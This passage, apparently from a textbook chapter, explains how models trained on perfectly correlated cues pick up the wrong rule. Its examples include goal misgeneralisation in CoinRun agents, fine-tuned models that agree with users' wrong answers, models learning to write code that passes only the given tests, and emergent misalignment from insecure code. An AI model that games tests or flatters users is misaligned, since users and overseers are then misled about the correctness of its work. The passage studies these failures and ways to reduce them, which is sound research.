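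They propose a new loss without this flaw. In experiments on estimating a model's error on new data, training with it produced more disagreement than training with earlier losses in almost 80% of the cases. Their proofs of failure don't cover D-BAT, but they note that D-BAT has no guarantee of this kind either. A better loss might make D-BAT's training more reliable, but whether maximum disagreement is the right aim would still depend on how often the cues conflict in the unlabelled data.

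The first author of DivDis has since worked on the selection stage. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, apply the idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. People want different things from a chatbot, so a single set of preference data can support several interpretations. Their method, HyRe, trains many heads on the data and gives each a weight that depends on its errors on a few labelled examples from one user:

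weight of head k ∝ exp(−total loss of head k)

If the loss is 1 for each wrong answer, a head that gets three examples wrong has about a twentieth of the weight of a head that gets them all right. One mistaken label changes the ratio between two heads' weights by a factor of at most 2.7, so it can't rule out a good head. A hundred heads add 0.03% to the size of a model with two billion parameters, and reweighting the heads requires no further training. HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks, using one to five labelled examples per user or task.

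HyRe makes its heads differ by giving them random starting values and adding the output of a different fixed random network to each one, with no penalty for similar heads. This seems to produce enough variety for preference data, where people disagree. On a diagonal dataset, all the heads might learn to use colour, and no choice of weights could then produce a shape classifier. Even on preference data, the available heads limit what reweighting can do. When the target was harmless answers, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model on harmlessness data reached 73.3%.

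## Perfectly correlated cues in game-playing agents and language models

A reward can be as ambiguous as a set of labels. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the agent can learn to pursue either.

### A coin at the end of every level

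In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned anything. Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an equal reward for reaching the right end. For every way τ of playing a training level,

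R(τ) = R′(τ)

so training on one reward is the same as training on the other, and the argument about the two companies applies. An agent can usually learn more about its environment by trying different actions, but here no action could move the coin.

The trained agent played these levels well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

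As with labels, a few exceptions made a large difference. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and more randomisation reduced the misses further. The exceptions can hardly have affected the reward for running right, because if an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into half of the randomly placed ones, it loses only 1% of the possible reward.

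The wall at the end of each level was a third cue. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent got there, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, so a single training run produced two different wrong goals.

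A similar experiment used a maze with a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. The trained agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents still relied on the location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, unless that region was quite large. This may be because cheese near the corner barely conflicts with the rule "go to the corner", whereas a coin in the middle of a level can be far from the end.

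In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not learn to find it by its location. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This matches the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

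Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a case that nobody designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, it had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the partner worked as well as finding the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and repeatedly lost points. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake, but it hadn't needed that information while its partner was right.

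### Two possible goals and one bit from a person

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent that works out several possible goals and chooses among them later, much as DivDis does with classifiers. It uses ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from Aligned AI, the company behind HappyFaces. The paper describes what goes into the algorithm and what comes out, but not how it works:

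1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right end and learns which situations bring a reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps. It gets no reward there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right end, and the other getting the coin.
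4. A person sees a high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one that shows the intended goal. This choice is one bit of information.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen function instead of a real reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
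|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, without the person's choice | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.70% |

Many coins lie on the way to the right end, so the fair comparison is with the agent that always moves right. Ordinary training beat that agent by 3.6 points and ACE beat it by 16.2. The best agent still missed 28% of the coins, although the paper presents the CoinRun problem as solved. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on random coin positions with the real reward, which would show how many of the missed coins were too hard to reach.

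Without the person's choice, the agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. A classifier can't compromise like this on a blue triangle, because it has to put the picture in one class. An agent can often get the coin and reach the end of the level, so it can sometimes satisfy both goals without knowing which one people want. This fails when the goals conflict, for example if getting the coin makes the end unreachable.

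### Grammar and surface features

During pretraining, language models learn to predict words in a large collection of text. Developers can then fine-tune the models by training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made diagonal datasets for fine-tuning. Each of their 20 tasks pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features.

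In one task, the grammatical feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the". Every positive training sentence has both features and every negative one has neither. Finding an "-ing" verb isn't enough to detect the grammatical feature, because that verb may not be the main one. "Cats who eat mice are purring" has the feature, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" doesn't, because its main verb is "purr".

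In the test sentences, the two features always disagree. They also come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar pattern of words. Warstadt and colleagues measured the preference with a linguistic bias score, the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels. The score is 1 if the model always follows grammar, −1 if it always follows the surface feature and 0 if it favours neither. When both classes and both answers are equally common,

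score = 2 × (share of answers that match the grammatical label) − 1

so a score of 0.5 means that the model follows grammar in three quarters of the sentences.

They tested 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa. They had pretrained 12 of them on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the other was the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion. To check that a model could learn a feature, they also fine-tuned it on a task where only that feature predicted the label. Models with little pretraining could already learn the grammatical features, but they still preferred the surface features when both predicted the label. Only the public version followed grammar with some regularity, so models needed far more text to prefer grammatical features than to detect them.

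The researchers also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the features disagreed and the label followed grammar. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to learn to rely on grammar, and the public version needed few or none. This fits Marty and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining makes complex cues easier for a network to use. But someone who wanted to detect the word "the" would have got worse results from the public version than from a model with less pretraining.

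### Examples and instructions in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and these examples can be diagonal. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of dialogues about sums such as j + o − 6. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of the unknown letters and then gave the answer. Every sum had two unknowns, so the examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". The model did well with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, so an instruction doesn't always determine which rule the model follows.

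Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) studied this more systematically in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* with AmbiBench, a benchmark in which each sentence has two features that could determine its class. For example, the prompt might label "The researcher is in the museum" as X and "The bear is in the meadow" as Y. The class could depend on whether the subject is human or on whether the place is indoors. If the next sentence puts the bear in the museum, the two rules give different answers.

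Some prompts included an instruction that named the feature, and others included the same instruction without naming it. When the feature wasn't named, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. The exception was negation, which people recognised as the intended feature every time, perhaps because it stands out to them. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close, while smaller models and models without such training did poorly.

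These models date from 2022, and current ones would probably follow the clear instruction much better. That wouldn't help them with the withheld feature, because neither the instruction nor the two examples contain the answer.

Further examples can replace the instruction if the features vary separately. When they do so independently and evenly, the chance that n examples still fit both features is

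2^(1 − n)

which is 50% for two examples and about 6% for five. With up to 20 examples, the best model identified the intended feature more reliably than the human participants. All the models did much worse than an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples rule out one feature.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues also fine-tuned a model without human-feedback training on 272 prompts from four of the tasks. Both features varied in these prompts, and the answers followed one of them. The model then did at least as well as the best human-feedback model on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance. A model can therefore get better at identifying which feature the labels follow, but it still needs examples in which the features are not perfectly correlated.

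### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

A recent experiment applied a diagonal dataset to larger language models. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started with CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, and sorted the reviews by sentiment and by whether they mention ambiance. They kept two of the four combinations for training and used the others as counter-examples:

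| | Mentions ambiance | Doesn't mention ambiance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | training | counter-example |
| Negative review | counter-example | training |

There were 4,038 training reviews and 4,279 counter-examples. Guessing the sentiment from the mention of ambiance would be right for only 49% of the two sets together, which is no better than chance, but the filter makes this guess right for every training review.

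The researchers fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on half of the training reviews. The prompt asked for each review's sentiment as a number, and the answers ranged from 0 to 4. They then measured how often the models followed ambiance on the counter-examples, that is, how often they gave a high score to a negative review that mentions ambiance or a low score to a positive one that doesn't. The models did this 40.3% of the time on average. A model that judged sentiment perfectly would never do it, and one that used only ambiance would always do it.

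This result is striking because the prompt named the task, and the models had learned from pretraining what "sentiment" means. Some of the 40.3% may be ordinary mistakes, since misjudging the sentiment of a counter-example looks the same as following ambiance. The average also leaves out runs that failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, so it probably overstates how often fine-tuning produces it.

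Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training would reduce the problem. Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers to related inputs or across repeated attempts. In one version, the model answers each prompt three times, then trains on the answer it was most confident in, without human labels. Across seven methods, reliance on ambiance fell in about half of the 173 runs. For the five methods that train a model on its own answers, the average change in the smaller models was −0.3 percentage points. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading hint and one without. One of these methods raised reliance on ambiance by 9.5 points and the other lowered it by 13.2, but neither effect was consistent enough across 20 runs to rule out chance.

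The lack of a clear effect makes sense because a model can follow ambiance as consistently as sentiment, and its own answers contain no new information about which cue people want it to follow.

The same study includes a second ambiguous training set. Users propose answers to problems about greatest common divisors, the answers are always correct, and the model confirms them. These examples, about 20 in all, fit both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says". After fine-tuning, the models agreed with wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. Consistency training tended to make this worse, and only a quarter of the runs reduced the agreement. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a uniform habit that persists when the prompt changes, so a method that favours stable answers strengthens it. In one model family, the effect was large in the base model and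 almost absent in the instruction-trained version.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to steer fine-tuning without any conflicting examples. They all require someone to supply the information those examples would have provided in another form.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) inspired the review experiment. Its method changes the training prompts so that they explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model trained on programs that pass the given tests but fail on other inputs might learn to write such programs whenever someone asks for code. With inoculation prompting, each training prompt asks for a program that works only on the given tests, and the prompts used at deployment leave this request out. In tests across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour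 without much effect on the skills the models were supposed to learn.

A likely explanation is that training changes a model only as far as its answers differ from the target. If the prompt already makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour, the loss is small, and training does little to make that behaviour the default. This would also explain their finding that a prompt works better as an inoculation if it elicits the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning.

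For the restaurant reviews, a suitable prompt would tell the model to give a high score whenever a review mentions ambiance. The developer supplies the missing information by describing the unwanted cue in words. This requires that someone has noticed the cue and that the model understands the description.

A model that has stopped using an unwanted cue in the standard test may still use it when the prompt changes. Models fine-tuned on insecure code often start to misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. The code fits both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be malicious". Earlier researchers reduced the broader misbehaviour by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still misbehaved under several other instructions,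 including harmless ones.

### Removing a concept from the model's internal activity

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, works on the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can sometimes find a direction v in the space of these lists that corresponds to a concept, such as ambiance. During fine-tuning, the method removes the part of the activity that lies along this direction:

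h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here v has length 1, so h′ contains nothing in that direction.

The linear model with two copies of one signal illustrates the effect this can have. Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let the activity be h = (3s, s), where the first number represents ambiance and the second represents sentiment. The model predicts w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and both weights start at zero.

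1. Ordinary training gives ambiance nine tenths of the prediction, as before.
2. Removing the direction v = (1, 0) changes the activity to h′ = (0, s).
3. The first weight now has no effect on the loss, so training leaves it at zero, and the second weight grows to 1.
4. When the full activity returns after fine-tuning, the prediction is 0 × 3s + 1 × s = s. The model uses only sentiment, even on reviews where the two cues disagree.

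Finding v, the direction for ambiance, is difficult. Comparing the average activity for positive and negative training reviews does not isolate it, because the averages are (3, 1) and (−3, −1) and the direction between them mixes the two cues. Removing that direction would leave h′ = (0, 0), with nothing for the model to learn from. Instead, v has to come from other texts in which ambiance and sentiment vary separately, or from a person who looks at which texts activate a direction and recognises the concept. In the second case, the person's judgement supplies the missing information. If the original model already gave some weight to ambiance, removing the concept during fine-tuning would not remove that weight.

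*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets an instruction determine which cues a model relies on when it is used. For example, a model that predicts a film's genre from its plot summary and poster could be instructed to ignore the poster's colours. The method adds a small trainable module for each kind of evidence, and the instruction sets a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much each module contributes.

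Their method trains the model on the true label when the instruction emphasises the intended evidence, and on a label derived from a shortcut when the instruction emphasises that shortcut. The two labels are always the same in a diagonal dataset, so they couldn't teach the gates to respond to the instruction. An optional part of the loss would still work, because it pushes each gate up or down according to the researchers' own classification of the evidence.

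### Letting the model ask

A model can also ask its user which task they mean. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) define a task as ambiguous if some solutions meet every stated requirement but are unacceptable to the user. They argue that guessing from what most people want will fail users whose intentions are unusual. A company that wants to sort shapes by colour might be such a user.

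Their method chooses questions by how well the possible answers would divide the remaining solutions:

1. The model proposes a number of solutions that fit the requirements so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It asks the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly.
5. The user's answer becomes a new requirement, and the process repeats.

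If all the proposed solutions are equally likely and a share pₐ of them would give answer a, the expected information from a question is

−(the sum, over all answers a, of pₐ × log₂ pₐ)

An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and an even split among three gives about 1.58 bits.

In the three-by-three grid of colours and shapes, how much information a question gives depends on which rules the model considers. If it considers only the colour rule and the shape rule, asking for the class of a blue triangle gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the rule. Asking "Does the class depend only on colour?" also gives 1 bit. If the model considers all 729 rules that fit the diagonal data, asking about the blue triangle gives 1.58 bits. The question about colour, which a person would find most natural, gives only 0.015 bits, because just one of the 729 rules follows colour throughout.

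Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on an animal-guessing game and on programming tasks. In the programming tasks, each question was a possible input to the program, and the answer was the correct output. Choosing questions by expected information led to better guesses and more accurate programs than having the model write a question directly. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, so newer models may need less help choosing questions.

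For the restaurant reviews, a useful question would ask the user to score a made-up review that praises the food without mentioning ambiance. The score would supply the missing information by labelling one off-diagonal example. The model has to create that example itself, which it can do only if its proposed solutions include both the sentiment rule and the ambiance rule. If they all use sentiment, or all use ambiance, no question will seem informative. In the animal game, asking for a "diverse and representative" set of solutions made the proposals more varied. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how a model should recognise that a task is ambiguous and how it should decide that it has asked enough questions.

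## Checking a claim that a method finds the right cue

A label on a blue triangle, a word in a prompt or a user's answer to a question can supply the information that a diagonal dataset lacks. Mucsányi and colleagues write that conference papers often claim to solve the problem from a diagonal training set alone, but usually rely on a "hidden ingredient", an unstated source of this information. To judge such a claim, one has to find that source and check whether the method's users would have it too.

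Mucsányi and colleagues sort the possible settings by what the developer has:

| | All training examples are diagonal | Some conflict, without attribute labels | Some conflict, with attribute labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No test inputs** | impossible | find the conflicting examples and give them more weight | give the conflicting examples more weight |
| **A few unlabelled test inputs** | train several classifiers and choose one | combine methods | combine methods |
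| **A few labelled test inputs** | train several classifiers and choose one | combine methods | combine methods |

The problem gets easier towards the right and bottom of the table. Only the top left cell is marked impossible, but a claim to have solved the case below it also deserves suspicion. Two companies that want different cues could have the same training set and the same unlabelled blue triangles, so somebody still has to tell the method which classifier to keep. Mucsányi and colleagues say they are not yet convinced this case can be solved in general.

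The table covers only examples and their labels. A method in the top left cell can still work if a class name or a pretrained model tells it what people want. A reader can look for such help with five checks:

1. Confirm that the conflict share ρ is exactly zero.
2. List every source of information the method uses.
3. Ask what chose the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the stopping point and the pretrained model.
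4. Look for the accuracy on every cue.
5. Swap the roles of the cues and run the method again.

### Counting the exceptions

The value of ρ alone doesn't reliably show whether a dataset is diagonal, because authors define the symbol differently. In the textbook, ρ is the share of conflicting examples, so a diagonal dataset has ρ = 0. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues use ρ for the probability that the unwanted cue matches the label, so a diagonal dataset has ρ = 1. The best evidence is a count of the training examples in every cell of the grid.

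Words such as "perfectly correlated" need the same care. Mucsányi and colleagues use them for a version of Colored MNIST in which the background colour goes with the digit, but the results they reprint come from training sets where the two match in 99.0% to 99.9% of images. The table compares ordinary training with ReBias, a method by Bahng and colleagues, on test images with random colours:

| Training images in which colour matches digit | Ordinary training | ReBias |
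|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% |

Guessing would score 10%, so going from about 60 exceptions to about 600 took ordinary training from guessing to nearly 90%.

The training data must also be the same for scores from two papers to be comparable. When half a percent of the images were exceptions, ordinary training scored 72.1% here but 35.3% in the experiments by Nam and colleagues, who used a different version of Colored MNIST.

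### Information leakage

Mucsányi and colleagues use the term information leakage for cases where developers get access to information that should be available only in deployment. Training on labelled test inputs is the obvious case, but they list several others. A developer might choose hyperparameters by their score on the test inputs, or just by looking at those inputs. Training on unlabelled test inputs also leaks information, as does using published benchmark scores to decide what to try next.

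None of this makes a method useless, but it does change the setting. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison includes only methods that use the same ingredients.

Tuning can make a method seem to find the right cue when it doesn't. Suppose that a training procedure, whatever its settings, produces a colour classifier nine times out of ten and a shape classifier otherwise. A developer who wants shape trains 20 networks with different settings and keeps the one that does best on labelled blue triangles. The chance that at least one of the 20 uses shape is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developer might then report that the winning settings make networks learn shape, when in fact the labels on the blue triangles were used to select a network that had learned shape by chance.

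The textbook's example is *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, which trains networks on three styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests them on a fourth. The paper compares three ways of dropping features during training, whose average scores on the unseen styles ranged from 81.05% to 82.91%, and selects the one with the highest average. Mucsányi and colleagues object that the styles no longer count as unseen once they have been used to make this choice. They recommend that authors specify how to choose hyperparameters as part of the method, make the choice with the development data, and use the test set about once per paper.

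Lee and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They compare worst-group accuracy on the test set after tuning in two ways, once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy:

| Dataset | Method | Tuned on worst group | Tuned on average | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 24.2 |
| Waterbirds | DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 4.6 |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 33.9 |
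| Waterbirds | CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 13.9 |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% | 40.5 |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% | 52.8 |
| CelebA | CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% | 28.3 |
| CelebA | DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 |

These are the ordinary versions of the datasets, in which the cues are only partly correlated. None of the four methods uses attribute labels in training, but tuning for worst-group accuracy requires an attribute label for every validation example. Without those labels, JTT and Learning from Failure lost between 24 and 53 points.

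JTT's lower scores are close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary training on the same datasets. The experiments differ, but the similarity suggests that most of JTT's advantage depended on the attribute labels used for tuning. Computing even the average scores requires labelled data from the target distribution, which is also outside information.

DivDis was much less sensitive to the choice, though its 55.0% on CelebA was well below what JTT and Learning from Failure reached with the better tuning. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide for tuning DivDis. This is consistent with the argument that source data can't identify the right cue, because the tuning only has to produce a good set of classifiers, and DivDis chooses the cue later with a few target labels.

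The choice of pretrained network can leak information in the same way. The accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT depends heavily on this choice, so a developer who picks the network by its accuracy on off-diagonal examples has made substantial use of those examples.

Leakage can also build up over years as many groups work on one benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary network on Waterbirds pictures with the backgrounds removed, to estimate the accuracy possible from the birds alone. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on the ordinary version of the dataset. Five of the methods they tested on the full pictures scored higher, up to 89.7%, which they see as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. Another possible explanation is that cut-out birds are harder for a network pretrained on whole photographs.

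### Reporting every cue and swapping the roles

Many papers report only worst-group accuracy for the wanted cue. With two classes and two cues, this limits what the other cue accuracy can be. Call the worst-group accuracy w. In the two diagonal cells, an answer that matches one cue matches the other, so accuracy on the unwanted cue is between w and 1. In the two off-diagonal cells, an answer that matches one cue contradicts the other, so it is between 0 and 1 − w. Averaging over the four cells gives

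w/2 ≤ accuracy on the unwanted cue ≤ 1 − w/2

If w is 90%, the accuracy on the unwanted cue is between 45% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from a network that ignores it. If w is 10%, that accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, so the reader needs the measured value.

Someone buying a product usually can't retrain it, but can test it on off-diagonal inputs. If the product follows the wanted cue on all of 50 randomly chosen inputs from one cell, the buyer can be 95% confident that its error rate in that cell is below 6%.

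The role swap tests whether a method would have worked if people had wanted the other cue. On a diagonal dataset, swapping the task changes none of the training labels. If nothing else changes, the second run repeats the first, and the method can't pass both. A method that passes both must have received something different the second time, such as a new prompt or new target labels, and that is the ingredient that determines which cue it finds. If the training set contains exceptions, where the cues disagree, their labels change with the task, so the swap requires retraining.

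Learning from Failure, which uses the mistakes of a deliberately biased network to find the conflicting examples, fails this test. On Colored MNIST it works when the task is to recognise the digit. When the task is to recognise the colour, the biased network gets the conflicting examples right too, so its mistakes no longer identify them. Mucsányi and colleagues say the method fails in this case and expect it to do worse than ordinary training, but they give no scores. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that assume the simpler cue is the spurious one.

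Li and colleagues also swapped the task and the cue when testing their own method on CelebA, where hair colour is partly correlated with gender. When the task was hair colour, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 84.3%. Ordinary training already recognised gender well, so when gender was the task there was little to correct, and the main question was whether the method did harm. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%.

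A method that passes in only one direction has a built-in preference. That preference can still be useful if the developers declare it, as they do for ReBias. ReBias trains its main network to be statistically independent of a second network that processes only small patches of the image. It therefore relies on the unwanted cue being visible in small patches, which is often true of texture and colour. A company might find this helpful for sorting objects by shape, but would know to avoid it for sorting them by colour.

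### The checks applied to SupER

SupER, the method by Liu and colleagues, uses the word "bird" to find the relevant part of a picture. They report a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on a fully correlated version of Waterbirds, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training.

**Conflict share.** The training set has 1,101 waterbirds on water, 3,694 landbirds on land and no other combinations, so the conflict share is zero. The theory behind SupER doesn't quite cover this case, because it assumes that the correlation r between two features (ρ in the paper) is strong but not perfect. The paper recommends keeping all features of the bird when nobody knows which one matters. The expected error is then proportional to 1/(1 − r²), which is about 5 when r is 0.9, 50 when r is 0.99 and 500 when r is 0.999. The theory gives no guarantee for two features of the bird that always change together.

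Besides the labelled pictures, SupER uses the prompt "a bird" and the pretrained model CLIP. Replacing "bird" with "animal" in the prompt lowered worst-group accuracy by 44.8 points, while replacing it with "songbird" lowered it by only 1.2. CLIP scored 47.9% when Liu and colleagues used it directly as the classifier, so it isn't simply supplying the answers. When they asked a language model for a word that covers both class names, it returned "bird". The missing information was therefore already in the class names, and they are open about using it.

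**Tuning and stopping.** Liu and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters for each dataset and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. That set has 1,199 pictures, including 599 in which the bird and background don't match. They write that SupER doesn't need this information and that they used it only for a fair comparison with earlier work. Using it is still leakage by the textbook's definition. The leakage probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since Group DRO, which also used group labels in training, reached only 56.5%. Stopping on diagonal validation pictures instead would show how much the leakage contributed.

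The paper doesn't give the network's accuracy when its predictions are scored against the background, but a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% means that this figure must be between about 40% and 60%, so the network is not simply following the background. The network also came close to the 83.0% that an ordinary network reached on this version of the dataset with the backgrounds removed.

The result is weaker when both cues belong to the thing named in the prompt. On face photographs where age and gender were correlated in 99.5% of the training images, SupER scored 62.8% on faces that broke this correlation, against 57.0% for ordinary training and 62.2% for Learning from Failure. The prompt was "human", which doesn't indicate whether age or gender matters.

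**Role swap.** Liu and colleagues describe the swap as a thought experiment but don't report running it. If the same pictures were labelled "water background" and "land background", the class numbers would stay the same but the background would become the right cue. To test this, one could replace the prompt "a bird" with one such as "a landscape", retrain SupER and compare its answers with the backgrounds. Both runs should use only diagonal pictures to choose the settings and the stopping point. Otherwise the validation labels would change along with the prompt, and it would be unclear which change had made the network switch cues.
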